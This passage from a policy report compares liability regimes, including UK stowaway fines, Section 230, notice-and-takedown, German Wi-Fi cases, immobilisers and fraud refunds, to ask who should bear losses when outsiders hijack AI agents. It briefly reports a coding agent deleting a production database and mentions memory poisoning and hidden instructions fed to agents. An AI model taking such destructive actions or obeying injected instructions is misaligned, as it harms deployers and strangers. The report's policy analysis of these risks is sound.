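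The records would make that difficult. Detections count the people officers catch, so a fall could mean fewer attempts or better hiding places. Someone who is caught near Calais and tries again can be counted twice. The Home Office told inspectors that it could not estimate how many stowaways got through. Its penalty database also required at least one stowaway per case, so staff entered one for every unsecured lorry, including those in which nobody had hidden.

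### From planes to lorries, trains and boats

The figures for any one route can also mislead because people move to another. In Simon Brown's account, people moved from planes to lorries after the airline fines, and from lorries to trains after the haulier fines. The government extended the scheme to rail freight on 1 March 2001 and to Eurotunnel's freight shuttle on 1 October.

The first explanation is plausible but incomplete. The airline fines began in 1987, and five years later officers were still finding fewer than 500 stowaways a year. The large rise came in the late 1990s, when wars in the former Yugoslavia and elsewhere had greatly increased the number of people seeking asylum in Britain. The fines may explain why people hid in lorries, but not why so many more were travelling. Stowaways moved to trains within a year of the lorry penalty, which makes a connection between those two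 more likely.

The largest suspected displacement is to small boats, which began to arrive in noticeable numbers in late 2018 and brought 20,301 people in the third quarter of 2022. Many Home Office officials believe tighter port security caused this shift. Bolt was more cautious, because lorry detections fell most steeply well before boat arrivals grew fastest. The number of people found in Britain after arriving by lorry even rose by a third in 2019, when boats were already crossing.

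Inspectors also checked whether people returned to lorries when winter weather made the sea crossing harder. Lorry detections were higher in the first and last quarters of 2023, which fits that pattern, but in 2022 and 2024 they were higher in the first half of the year. Bolt found no clear evidence of a direct link, though he thought a lasting fall in boat crossings would probably push some people back towards lorries and other ports.

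So the count at Dover or Calais cannot show how many fewer people entered Britain. A fine that covered only some agents would have the same problem. If companies secured their email agents and reported fewer hijackings, outsiders might have moved to browser agents or to agents that private users run at home.

### The 2025 inspection

Bolt's inspectors examined the scheme in late 2024 and found that it often punished the behaviour it was meant to encourage, such as reporting stowaways. The Home Office's guidance for drivers, *Clandestine entrant civil penalty scheme*, tells anyone who suspects someone is hiding in their vehicle to contact the police or Border Force. Yet many drivers who did so after reaching Britain received a fine.

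In October 2023 the owner of a camper van found two stowaways during a crossing to Portsmouth and told the ferry company, which informed Border Force. The normal penalty was £12,000. Officials reduced it to £3,000 because the owner had followed the rules and reported the stowaways, but they kept the £3,000 for its "educational value". After the owner appealed, the Home Office cancelled the fine and agreed to settle the legal costs.

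*Roth* had described the same problem more than twenty years earlier. Three of the drivers in that case discovered stowaways on the motorway to London, and would never have been penalised if they had not called the police. A driver who knows this has a reason to let stowaways out at the next lay-by and say nothing. Managers of the scheme agreed that drivers who report stowaways should not be fined, but said they lacked the staff to write the guidance. Any duty to report incidents with agents would need to avoid giving deployers the same reason to stay silent.

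Careful companies complained that a driver who followed every security rule except one could receive the same penalty as a driver who followed none, because the discount required full compliance. One haulier was fined even though it had secured a trailer so well that the stowaway could not get in and lay on top of it instead. In another case, a man crawled onto the chassis of a lorry as it left a guarded truck stop in Calais, after the driver had finished his checks. The company eventually paid nothing, but the driver still owed £1,843. The Home Office told inspectors that the driver could have done nothing more, but that a penalty was appropriate under its stricter rules.

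A company in that position has little reason to spend more on security. It may even have struggled to get the discount for accreditation, since 64 applications were pending in November 2024, the oldest for seven months.

Notices also arrived late. Border Force had stopped giving drivers paperwork at the port because it was short of staff, so some first heard of a penalty several months later. By then they might have deleted video or thrown away records that would have helped their defence. Some notices concerned incidents up to six years old, but since 2023 the Home Office has had to issue a penalty within 180 days. A deployer would have the same difficulty defending itself if it received a notice about a hijacking after its logs had expired.

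The Home Office had collected £10.1 million, or about 28%, of the £36.5 million in penalties (after reductions) that it imposed between January 2022 and early September 2024. It had recovered 32% of what owners owed and 23% of what drivers owed. The maximum fine is a poor guide to what the scheme costs people, because few can pay it. Staff described one driver's penalty that fell from £64,000 to £180 after they looked at the driver's income.

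Officers could stop lorries belonging to companies with unpaid penalties, but between February 2023 and November 2024 they stopped 415 by mistake. In about half of these cases, somebody had already paid in full.

Most of these faults arose because the penalty team had too few staff. It needed an estimated 95 after the 2023 changes and worked with about 40 for the first year. Bolt recommended that the Home Office either provide enough staff or reform the scheme to match what it was willing to spend. He also called for an annual report assessing whether the fines deterred anyone. Inspectors had noted the lack of such an assessment as early as 2009.

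### The 2026 change

The Home Office has since restored some protection for careful drivers. Backhouse Jones' *Border Force fines reduced to zero for accredited, compliant hauliers* (2026) explains that, from 1 January 2026, drivers can benefit from their employer's accreditation. If the employer belongs to the scheme and everyone has followed the rules, both can have their fines reduced to zero. The law firm attributes the change to pressure from the industry, successful court challenges and the inspection.

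Smith (2026), writing on behalf of the Road Haulage Association in *Home Office rules offer route to £0 clandestine fines*, points out that the maximum is still £10,000. The table shows how the rules have treated a driver with no previous penalties and one stowaway, leaving aside means testing and special discretion.

| Date of the incident | Careless driver | Driver who followed every rule |
|---|---|---|
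| April 2000 to late 2002 | £2,000 | Nothing, if the driver could prove the defence |
| Late 2002 to February 2023 | Up to £2,000 | Nothing, if the driver could prove the defence |
| February 2023 to December 2025 | £6,000 | £3,000 |
| Since January 2026 | £6,000 | Nothing if the employer is accredited, otherwise £3,000 |

After three years of fining blameless drivers, the government has largely returned to the rule of 2000, except that a careful driver now also needs an employer that has applied for accreditation and had its application processed. This suits a large haulier better than a person who drives their own van, and an accreditation scheme for agents could favour large deployers in the same way.

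### A driverless lorry

Suppose a company sends a driverless lorry from a warehouse in Belgium to another in Kent. It stops at night to recharge near Calais. A man cuts through the fabric roof, climbs in and pulls the flap closed behind him, and a dog finds him at the port. The lorry had no driver to check the fabric for cuts after the stop, as a driver would have had to do.

The company chose to send the lorry without a driver, so its liability should depend on what it put in the driver's place. It could argue that it should pay nothing because nobody was there to make the check, but accepting that argument would let a company benefit from removing the driver to save money. In *Carroll Towing*, the bargee's absence reduced the damages the barge owner recovered.

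Under the 2023 code, a company could, oddly, halve its possible bill by removing the person who was supposed to look for stowaways. With a careless driver on board, the penalties for the driver and the owner would each start at £6,000, and the owner could have to pay the whole £12,000. Without a driver, there is only the owner's £6,000.

A careful haulier with no drivers might face a larger penalty than an equally careful one with drivers. To become accredited, a haulier has to submit the instructions and training it gives its drivers, along with the checklists they have completed. A company with no drivers has none of these, however good its locks are. Unless officials accepted something else in their place, it could reduce its penalty to £3,000 but not to zero.

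The code already covers one kind of unaccompanied vehicle, a trailer that a driver leaves at a port for somebody else to ship. In the Home Office's example, a trailer arrives from Santander with a broken security cord. Its operator pays no penalty because it is accredited and has a record, endorsed by the port authorities, that the trailer was secure when they took charge of it. A driverless lorry is different because nobody else has taken charge of it. Its owner can still track it, choose where it stops and order it to turn back, much as a deployer can with an agent.

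The company could replace the driver's check by using a hard-sided trailer, recharging inside a guarded depot, paying somebody to inspect the lorry before it boards, or fitting sensors. At Calais and Coquelles, a detection system called ClanTect accounted for about 11% of detection incidents between January 2022 and November 2024, although it sometimes raises false alarms and cannot work at Dunkirk because of vibrations from ferries and traffic. If the company had taken sensible steps like these and the man still got in, a fine would punish it for bad luck. But the company would already be at fault before the lorry left Belgium if all it had done was remove the driver from an ordinary fabric-sided lorry.

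Suppose the company fits a sensor, which raises the alarm when the lorry is already in Kent. The company calls the police, who find a stowaway. Under the 2023 rules, the company could receive a penalty that it would have avoided without the sensor, because the man might have left unseen at the warehouse. That risk gives the company a financial reason to switch the sensor off.

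## Intermediary liability of platforms and network owners

Intermediaries are the websites, search engines and internet providers that store or pass on what other people supply. Some of those people use the service to defame, defraud or infringe copyright. Lawmakers have mostly treated intermediaries more leniently than British hauliers, which can owe a penalty for a stowaway they knew nothing about. A large platform handles millions of items a day, and few countries hold it liable for an item that nobody has drawn to its attention.

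The main laws differ in what triggers a duty to act. Under section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, almost nothing triggers one. Under US copyright law and the EU's rules for hosting companies, a report that particular material is illegal usually does. Newer laws in the EU and Britain require platforms to look for risks before anyone complains.

### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. By that reasoning, a service that screened nothing was safer from liability than one that tried to moderate. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service, or a user of one, as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The main exceptions cover federal crimes and intellectual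 property.

The protection still applies after a service receives a complaint. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone had posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked AOL for help. A federal appeals court held that AOL was not liable, even after his requests. It reasoned that if a complaint could create liability, services would delete whatever anyone objected to, because investigating a complaint takes far more work than deleting a post.

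The objection is that a platform may then have no legal reason to stop a harm it knows about. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend set up fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and more than 1,000 men responded, many of whom went to Herrick's home or workplace expecting sex. Herrick complained to Grindr dozens of times. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his claims, largely because of section 230.

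Some claims against platforms survive Section 230 immunity. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a modelling website knew two men were using it to find victims and failed to warn her. The Ninth Circuit let her claim proceed because a warning would not have required the company to remove or change anything its users had posted. A deployer that knew someone was hijacking its agent and gave no warning could face a similar claim.

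### The exception for sex trafficking

Congress narrowed section 230 in April 2018 with a law known as FOSTA. It allowed more lawsuits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and created a federal crime of running an online platform with intent to promote prostitution. The US Government Accountability Office later reviewed how prosecutors and victims had used the new offence.

GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that prosecutors had brought one case under FOSTA's new provision by March 2021. Officials said that the law was new and that older statutes worked well. From 2014 to 2020, the Justice Department brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled platforms used for commercial sex, nearly all of them under other laws. No victim had received compensation under the FOSTA provision, and a court had dismissed the only civil suit to rely on it.

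Many platform owners moved their operations abroad, and buyers and sellers spread across advertising sites, review boards, dating sites and social media. According to a 2019 FBI document, identifying victims and traffickers had become much harder. Investigators were familiar with Backpage, the largest site, and it had generally answered their legal requests, but foreign sites often did not.

FOSTA was not the only cause of this, since the authorities seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law. GAO also did not measure the amount of trafficking. Figures on new federal trafficking cases show defendants using other sites after 2018, but prosecutors were bringing fewer cases overall, so a decline in cases is weak evidence about the number of victims.

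Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) reports that critics had predicted the law would miss its target, harm sex workers and chill free speech. GAO's findings support the first prediction. Its review covered prosecutions and compensation, so it did not test the other two.

### Notice and takedown

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which dates from 1998, gives online hosts a safe harbour from liability for what their users copy if they follow a set procedure. A copyright owner who finds an illegal copy sends the host a notice that identifies the work and the copy. The host promptly removes the copy and tells the user, who can reply with a counter-notice. If the user does so and the owner does not sue, the host restores the material after at least ten working days.

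According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the safe harbour also requires a provider to have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers and to reasonably carry it out. Compliance is voluntary, and a provider that falls short is liable only if some other rule makes it liable.

The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 applied a similar principle to all illegal content. A hosting company was not liable for material it did not know about, but had to act promptly once it knew. Governments could not order it to monitor everything. The Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, keeps these rules and adds procedures for reporting material and explaining removals to users.

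Some American laws now set a deadline for platforms to remove content. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires them to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid report, as Axios notes. The rule also covers images made with AI.

Notice and takedown divides the work sensibly. A songwriter can recognise a pirated song more easily than a web host can, and the host can remove it more cheaply than a court can. But a host that doubts a notice takes a legal risk by leaving the material up and almost none by deleting it, so it may delete a good deal of legal material.

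The best-known evidence on the accuracy of copyright removal requests comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). A team of law graduates hand-checked a random sample from more than 108 million requests sent over six months, most of them to Google's web search. Nearly 30% of the sampled requests were of questionable validity. In about one in 25, the material did not match the allegedly copied work, which would amount to some 4.5 million requests in the full set. Others failed to identify the work properly or ignored a possible fair use defence.

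A separate sample of requests to Google's image search was worse, as 70% of them raised serious doubts. One person had sent 53% of the sample, and all of those requests were probably invalid. The published shares imply that about 36% of the other requests were doubtful.

Google acted on 97.5% of takedown requests, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*. It must therefore have granted most of the doubtful ones, although some of these may have been valid. The samples contained no counter-notices, which are meant to correct mistakes.

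Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* fairly objects that these figures describe notices sent mainly to Google, not all notices. Urban and colleagues also interviewed and surveyed nearly three dozen companies, and most of the online services among them still received few notices and had people read them. Google helped fund the study, but the researchers report that it neither directed the work nor saw the results before publication.

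There is much less research on illegal material that hosts wrongly leave up. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021) notes that many people who study takedown have a particular interest in free expression, and that more data from the victims' side would be useful. The 30% figure also does not show whether takedown reduced copying. Copyright owners told Urban's team that foreign piracy sites ignored their notices.

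### *Cox v. Sony*

American internet providers had a reason to act on notices only if they could be held liable for ignoring them. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court removed most of that risk.

Over about two years, a company working for Sony and other music businesses sent the internet provider Cox Communications 163,148 notices about connections that subscribers were using to share music illegally, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Knowledge Is Not Complicity* (2026). Cox had a system of warnings and suspensions that could end in termination, but the music companies alleged that it consistently failed to cut off known repeat infringers. An earlier ruling had denied Cox the safe harbour for this reason. A jury found Cox liable for the copying of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, nearly $100,000 per work.

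The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove intent in two ways, by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement. Even knowing that a particular subscriber will probably infringe again is not enough to make the provider liable.

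Knowledge alone therefore no longer makes an American intermediary liable for contributory copyright infringement. Vicarious liability, a separate doctrine, doesn't require knowledge, but it applies only if the intermediary profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The appeals court had rejected the vicarious liability claim against Cox because the company charged a flat monthly fee regardless of what its subscribers did, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling.

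Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law needlessly. She argued that internet providers would now have little reason to comply with section 512. The majority replied that a safe harbour is only a defence and cannot create liability. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) finds the majority's opinion easy to criticise, partly for how it uses the word "intent".

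Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, expects *Cox* to come up in disputes about AI systems that misbehave without anyone intending it. But *Cox* interprets copyright law, and negligence does not require intent, so a deployer could not defeat a negligence claim just by showing that it never meant outsiders to use its agent.

### Duties to look for risks in advance

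The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services create. These include illegal content, harm to children and effects on elections. The assessment must also consider whether people could manipulate the service, including through automated exploitation. Companies must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

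Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers many more services, including small forums. Each must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice, and a service that follows the relevant code is treated as having complied with these duties. Ofcom has enforced them since March 2025 and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

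Supporters of such duties argue that a platform knows its design better than any victim and can change it before somebody gets hurt. For example, it could stop adults from messaging children they do not know, which a takedown notice could not do. Critics reply that platforms are assessing themselves against vague standards and will produce paperwork, or remove legal material to be safe. Compliance is also hardest for small services. Several British hobby forums announced that they would close before the duties took effect, citing the cost and the legal risk.

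There is still little evidence on whether risk assessments have reduced illegal content. The clearest early figures are for a more specific British duty, in force since July 2025, to check that visitors to pornography sites are adults. Ofcom reported that visits from Britain fell by about a third in the following months. But use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a British visitor appear to be abroad, more than doubled that summer before falling back. Some of the missing visits were therefore probably still made from Britain but not counted as British.

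### Blocking one piracy site or many

Researchers have measured this kind of displacement more carefully for piracy. British courts can order internet providers to block a website without finding the providers at fault. Providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then one of the most popular piracy sites, in 2012. They blocked 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014.

Brett Danaher and colleagues studied all three rounds in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020). Using records of a panel's online activity, they compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never done so. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone led its users to switch to other piracy sites or get around the block with VPNs, but did not increase their viewing on legal services. After each of the two larger rounds, piracy fell among the affected users, and their use of paid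 legal services rose by roughly 7% to 12%.

The comparison is fairly convincing because new films and price changes would have affected both groups. VPNs may conceal some of the remaining piracy, but they would not explain the rise in legal viewing. The most likely reason for the difference is effort. A user can replace one lost site in a minute but may decide that a subscription is less trouble than replacing dozens.

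Protecting many agents at once might not have the same benefit. Most people who pirated films had a legal alternative they were willing to use, but a fraudster who gives up on agents is more likely to turn to another kind of fraud.

### A wireless network left running

The deployer of an unattended agent is more like the owner of an open wireless network than like a website operator. The owner switches on a router and leaves it running. A stranger within range can use it without asking, and anyone who traces the stranger's wrongdoing will find the owner's address.

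In September 2006, somebody used a German man's home network to share a song online while he was on holiday. The music company that held the rights sued him. In May 2010, Germany's Federal Supreme Court ruled that he did not owe damages, because he had not shared the song himself, but it granted an injunction against him. Under the German doctrine of *Störerhaftung* (roughly, "interferer liability"), courts can grant injunctions against people who contribute to an infringement without committing it and have failed to take reasonable precautions. These people may also have to pay the legal costs of the warning letter that rights holders send before suing.

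According to Schweda's *BGH Finds WLAN Operator Liable* (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2010), the court accepted that the security system on the man's router was adequate for 2006, but faulted him for keeping the manufacturer's password. It judged him by what was normal for private users when he installed the router, and did not expect him to keep up with every advance in security. In 2016 the court added that an owner may keep a factory password if it is unique to that router. How much an owner has to do therefore depends partly on how safe the product is when it leaves the factory, and the same could be true of agents.

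### *McFadden*

Tobias McFadden ran a shop near Munich that sold lighting and sound systems. To attract customers, he offered free wireless internet without a password. In 2010 someone used the network to offer a piece of music for download. Sony sent McFadden a warning, and he went to court for a ruling that he was not liable. The Munich court asked the EU's highest court whether European law protected him.

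The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-484/14 Tobias Mc Fadden v Sony Music Entertainment Germany* (2016) ruled partly for each side. It held that Mc Fadden was a "mere conduit", a service that only passes information along. To qualify, a service must not start the transmission, choose its recipient, or select or change its contents. A conduit does not owe damages for what third parties do with its connection.

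A court could still order McFadden to prevent further infringements. The judges considered three measures. They ruled out monitoring all the traffic, which the E-Commerce Directive forbids, and shutting down the connection, which would interfere too much with his business. They thought the third, a password, could deter infringement, provided that users had to reveal their identity to get it. Woods (2016) explains that the court thought rejecting the only remaining measure would deprive copyright owners of any protection.

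The court reasoned from deterrence and had no figures showing that passwords reduce copying. Wolters Kluwer's *Mc Fadden Drills Another Hole in the E-Commerce Directive* criticises the measure's burdens, since a café could no longer just print the password on its menu and anonymous use of such networks could become practically impossible. It also points out that owners could still have to pay a rights holder's costs of seeking an injunction, which weakened their protection from damages.

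The equivalent of the password requirement in McFadden would be a rule that an agent acts only for people whose identity it has checked. This would suit an agent that handles one family's email, but it would be awkward for a shop whose agent answers questions from the public, as the password was for cafés.

### What changed when Germany repealed the liability

Germany changed its liability law in October 2017, mainly to encourage public wireless internet. Two years later, the federal government accepted in a report to parliament that the old liability had discouraged people from offering open networks (Bundesregierung, 2019). Germany had about 15,000 free public hotspots at the end of 2014, or 1.9 for every 10,000 people, according to an expert statement, *Stellungnahme für den Deutschen Bundestag* (2017). Queder, Angenendt and Wernick (2017), in *Bedeutung und Entwicklungsperspektiven von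 öffentlichen WLAN-Netzen in Deutschland*, put the country near the bottom of the EU.

Under the new law, rights holders could no longer obtain damages, an ordinary injunction or the cost of warning letters from the owner of a network that strangers had misused. Instead, if they had no other remedy, they could ask a court to order the owner to block access to the infringing material, as long as this was reasonable and proportionate.

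In July 2018 the Federal Supreme Court widened that blocking right in a case about the video game *Dead Island*, which someone had shared through a connection whose owner relayed anonymous traffic from the Tor network. The court extended the right to wired connections and held that possible measures ranged from requiring a password to blocking access completely. An owner therefore no longer had to pay for the first infringement but might still have to secure the network afterwards.

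Nobody measured the effects well. The government admitted that it had no reliable figures for the number of hotspots, so it relied on surveys and on what interested groups told it. In a representative survey for the digital industry association Bitkom, 84% of hotspot users thought that free public networks had become more common in the previous two years. But in a survey for eco, another industry association, only 36.7% of respondents felt that they could get onto public networks more often (*Stellungnahme zur Auswertung des 3. Telemedien-Änderungsgesetzes*, 2019).

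The surveys asked different questions, and Bitkom's figure covers only people who already used hotspots and were therefore more likely to notice new ones. Even if the number of hotspots did rise, the repeal may not be the reason, as the groups the government consulted disagreed about whether the law or growing demand was responsible. Queder and colleagues had expected the repeal to produce more networks run by cafés and pubs, but to make little difference to large professional networks, for which liability was a minor concern. A count of both kinds of network before and after 2017 could have tested this.

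Network owners reported fewer warning letters and a calmer legal situation, but they were unsure what security measures a court might require. Some law firms still sent payment demands, apparently hoping owners did not know the law had changed. Rights holders defended the letters as a way of finding out whether the owner or a stranger had committed the infringement.

The largest gap is that the government's report contains no figures on how much illegal copying took place over open networks before or after the repeal. A sharp rise in copying after the repeal would have been some evidence that the old liability had prevented it. Germany's experience suggests that liability discouraged people from sharing their connections, but it does not show whether liability protected copyright.

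### Whether section 230 covers an agent's own acts

An American deployer whose agent harms a stranger may try to rely on section 230. The deployer would have to show that someone else provided the information at issue and that the lawsuit treats the deployer as the publisher or speaker of that information.

A Section 230 defence is most plausible when the agent only passes on an outsider's words. The statute protects users as well as services, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) the Supreme Court of California applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's defamatory article. If an outsider got an agent to forward a libellous email unchanged, the agent's deployer could make a similar argument.

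Section 230 protection is much weaker when the agent writes the message. The statute does not protect anyone who is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Courts often ask whether the defendant contributed materially to what made it unlawful. If an outsider hints that someone is a thief and the agent turns the hint into a detailed accusation, the agent has supplied much of the harmful content. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that section 230 might not protect text that an AI system generates. A court would still have to decide whether the text comes from the deployer, the provider or both.

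Section 230 should rarely matter when an agent does something other than communicate. If an agent transfers someone's savings to a thief, a victim who sues over the transfer does not need to treat the deployer as a publisher. The same applies when an agent deletes a database or overloads a server.

European deployers would have similar trouble claiming to be mere conduits. When Ash emailed a false accusation to its contacts, it started the transmission, chose the recipients and wrote the text. A service that does any of these does not qualify for the protection McFadden received.

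### Notices about agents

Notice and takedown works when somebody reads the notice and can still undo most of the harm. A host can delete a pirated film that has been online for a week, and the owner loses only that week's sales. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted a production database in nine seconds. Even if an outsider had caused the deletion, a rule like the Take It Down Act's would have given the company 48 hours to respond when the database was already gone.

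Notices would be more useful against slow or continuing exploitation, such as the poisoned memories in the AgentCore demonstration or the nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux. In such cases, a deployer that received a credible warning and left the agent running would have little excuse. The person affected would first have to find out whose agent it was. Agents could make this easier by including a contact address in their messages.

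A person, or at least a system separate from the agent, should read complaints sent to that address. If the agent handled its own complaints, outsiders would have another way to give it hidden instructions. The agent also should not stop automatically after every complaint. Urban's findings suggest that many notices would be mistaken, and a competitor could shut down a shop's agent by sending a few. The deployer could instead suspend only the disputed power, such as making payments, while someone checks the complaint.

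Only precautions already in place can help against attacks that take seconds. A German decision of 2010 is therefore a better starting point than takedown law, because the court looked at how a man had secured his router before he went on holiday. But the court judged his precautions by the standards that applied when he installed the router. That may be fair for a home router, but an agent that was reasonably secure when deployed could become an easy target within months.

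## Stolen cars, payment fraud and infected computers

Researchers have measured the effects of rule changes more carefully for car theft, payment fraud and infected computers than for stowaways or open wireless networks. In all three cases, outsiders exploit something that someone else owns or runs. Lawmakers and industries made different parties responsible for prevention, including car makers, shops, banks and internet providers, and the results varied widely.

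### Engine immobilisers in Europe

An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a car from starting without its own key. It prevents hot-wiring, a popular way of stealing cars until the 1990s. In November 1995 the EU adopted a directive requiring immobilisers in all new passenger cars from October 1998. American courts had long disagreed over whether owners who left keys in their cars should be liable for what thieves did with them. The EU directive put the duty on manufacturers, and owners only had to take the key with them.

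Manufacturers began to comply before the deadline. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. Immobilisers reached the American market at about the same time, but twenty years later only about a third of cars on American roads had one, compared with almost 90% in the Netherlands.

*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used Dutch records of cars stolen from 1995 to 2008 to compare protected and unprotected cars of the same model. The 24 models studied got the immobiliser as standard in different years between 1995 and 1998, so the comparison could allow for national changes in theft and for a car's age, which affects its risk of theft. Better policing, for example, would have protected old and new cars alike, so it could not explain a sudden drop in theft that began with the first protected cars of each model.

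In an average year, thieves took 3.9 of every 1,000 cars without a standard immobiliser and 1.9 of every 1,000 with one. The effect in the first version of the study amounts to a fall of about 51%, close to the difference between these two rates. The study reports it as 72%, but that figure is a difference between logarithms, which overstates large falls when read as a percentage.

Part of that gap arose because thieves turned to older cars. The study estimates, imprecisely, that thefts of unprotected cars rose by 26% as a result. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), reports an overall reduction in thefts of 40% after allowing for this displacement. Manufacturers had to fit 34 cars with immobilisers, at €50 each, to prevent one theft. The total of €1,700 is well below the €6,600 or so that British researchers had estimated a vehicle theft costs society.

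The immobiliser protected cheap cars best. Theft fell by about half for the smallest models, but van Ours and Vollaard found no clear effect for executive cars. Joyriders probably gave up when hot-wiring stopped working, while some professionals stole keys from homes and changing rooms or took cars away on trucks. Thieves took about ten years to defeat the electronics. The study found no sign that they had switched to motorcycles, since motorcycle theft was already falling, but it did not investigate other crimes.

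Evidence from other countries supports the Dutch results. In Australia and Canada, car theft fell earlier in the regions that introduced immobilisers earlier (Farrell and Brown, 2015). *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) found that thefts of cars with immobilisers in the United States fell by 80% relative to a matched group of cars without them.

A similar Dutch rule for houses may even have helped people it did not cover. From 1999, builders had to fit burglary-proof windows and doors in new homes. Van Ours and Vollaard's *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* reports that the yearly burglary rate in those homes fell from 1.1% to 0.8%. Burglars also seemed to avoid older homes next to the new ones, perhaps because the whole street had become less promising.

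### Kia and Hyundai thefts in the United States

The United States never required immobilisers, and for years Kia and Hyundai left them out of many cheaper American models. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by insurers, found that immobilisers were standard on 26% of the two companies' 2015 models, compared with 96% of other makers' models.

In 2021 and 2022, videos on social media showed how to start Kias and Hyundais that lacked immobilisers by removing a cover on the steering column and turning the ignition with a USB plug. Insurance claims for stolen Kias and Hyundais rose more than tenfold between the first half of 2020 and the first half of 2023. Canada had required immobilisers since 2007, so the companies' Canadian cars did not have this weakness. By February 2023, the American road safety regulator had linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

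That month the companies began offering free software that stops the car from starting unless the key is in the ignition. The institute later found that cars with the update had about half as many theft claims as the same models without it. Owners who went to a dealer for the update may also have parked more carefully, so the software may not explain the whole difference. Updated cars had more vandalism claims, probably because thieves broke in before discovering that the trick no longer worked.

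The weakness had existed for about a decade before thefts rose sharply. A manufacturer looking only at past thefts would have seen little reason to spend money fixing it. Once the method was public, the companies had to persuade millions of owners to bring their cars in for repair.

### Counterfeit cards in American shops

A criminal can easily copy the magnetic stripe on a payment card, but not the chip. Until 2015, the bank that issued the genuine card usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit in an American shop. Shops therefore had little reason to buy terminals that could read chips.

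On 1 October 2015, the card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, changed their rules so that the shop bore the loss if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could not read the chip. The bank still bore the loss if it had not issued a chip card, or if both sides had adopted chips. This was a contractual version of Calabresi's idea of placing losses on the cheapest cost avoider. Nobody had to argue about whether the shop had taken reasonable care, because the test was whether it had a working chip terminal.

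Banks issued chip cards and shops replaced their terminals, although many shops missed the deadline. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at American shops with chip terminals fell by 76% between September 2015 and December 2018. Some of that fraud may have moved to shops that had not upgraded. Petrol stations, whose pumps are expensive to replace, had until April 2021 to upgrade, and criminals kept using copied cards there.

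Remote card fraud, mostly online and by telephone, also rose, from $3.40 billion in 2015 to $4.57 billion in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve. Total card fraud increased by about 6%, even though in-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion.

These figures don't measure how many criminals changed methods. Online shopping was growing quickly, and criminals would have followed it to some extent anyway. But remote fraud grew by about a third in a year, much faster than online sales, so displacement probably explains part of the rise. The new rule gave shops a strong reason to protect their tills, but a chip doesn't stop anyone from typing a stolen card number into a website.

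### Refunds for scam victims in Britain

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account, for example by posing as a builder and emailing false bank details. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Banks that had signed a voluntary code repaid 68% of their customers' losses that year, and other payment firms repaid 17%. The bank that held the criminal's account generally paid nothing.

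Since October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required banks to refund scam victims for most domestic transfers. The victim's bank must normally repay the money within five business days, up to £85,000, and the bank that received the payment bears half the cost. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who did not take enough care, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability made the scam materially harder to avoid. The rule does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

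The most detailed evidence on the results is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the PSR, which covers the refund rule's first year. Banks told Frontier that they had tightened checks on outgoing payments and on accounts that receive stolen money. They said the rule was an important reason, along with their existing plans to protect customers.

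The value of scam payments sent through Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 a month to 35,000, then rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of small scams. Victims of investment scams often take months or years to realise they have been deceived, so the first-year figures cannot show the effect on long-running scams.

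The evaluators could not compare banks under the rule with banks outside it, because the rule covered the whole market at once. They relied partly on the finding that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. This is only moderate evidence that liability caused the fall. Those firms had the most room to improve, but firms often do better after an unusually bad year anyway.

Some scams seem to have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Frontier Economics put the rise in international scams at £39 million a year. If the rule caused all of that rise, it offset more than half of the fall in domestic scams. The evaluators also heard that criminals were using more cryptocurrency, but could not measure this.

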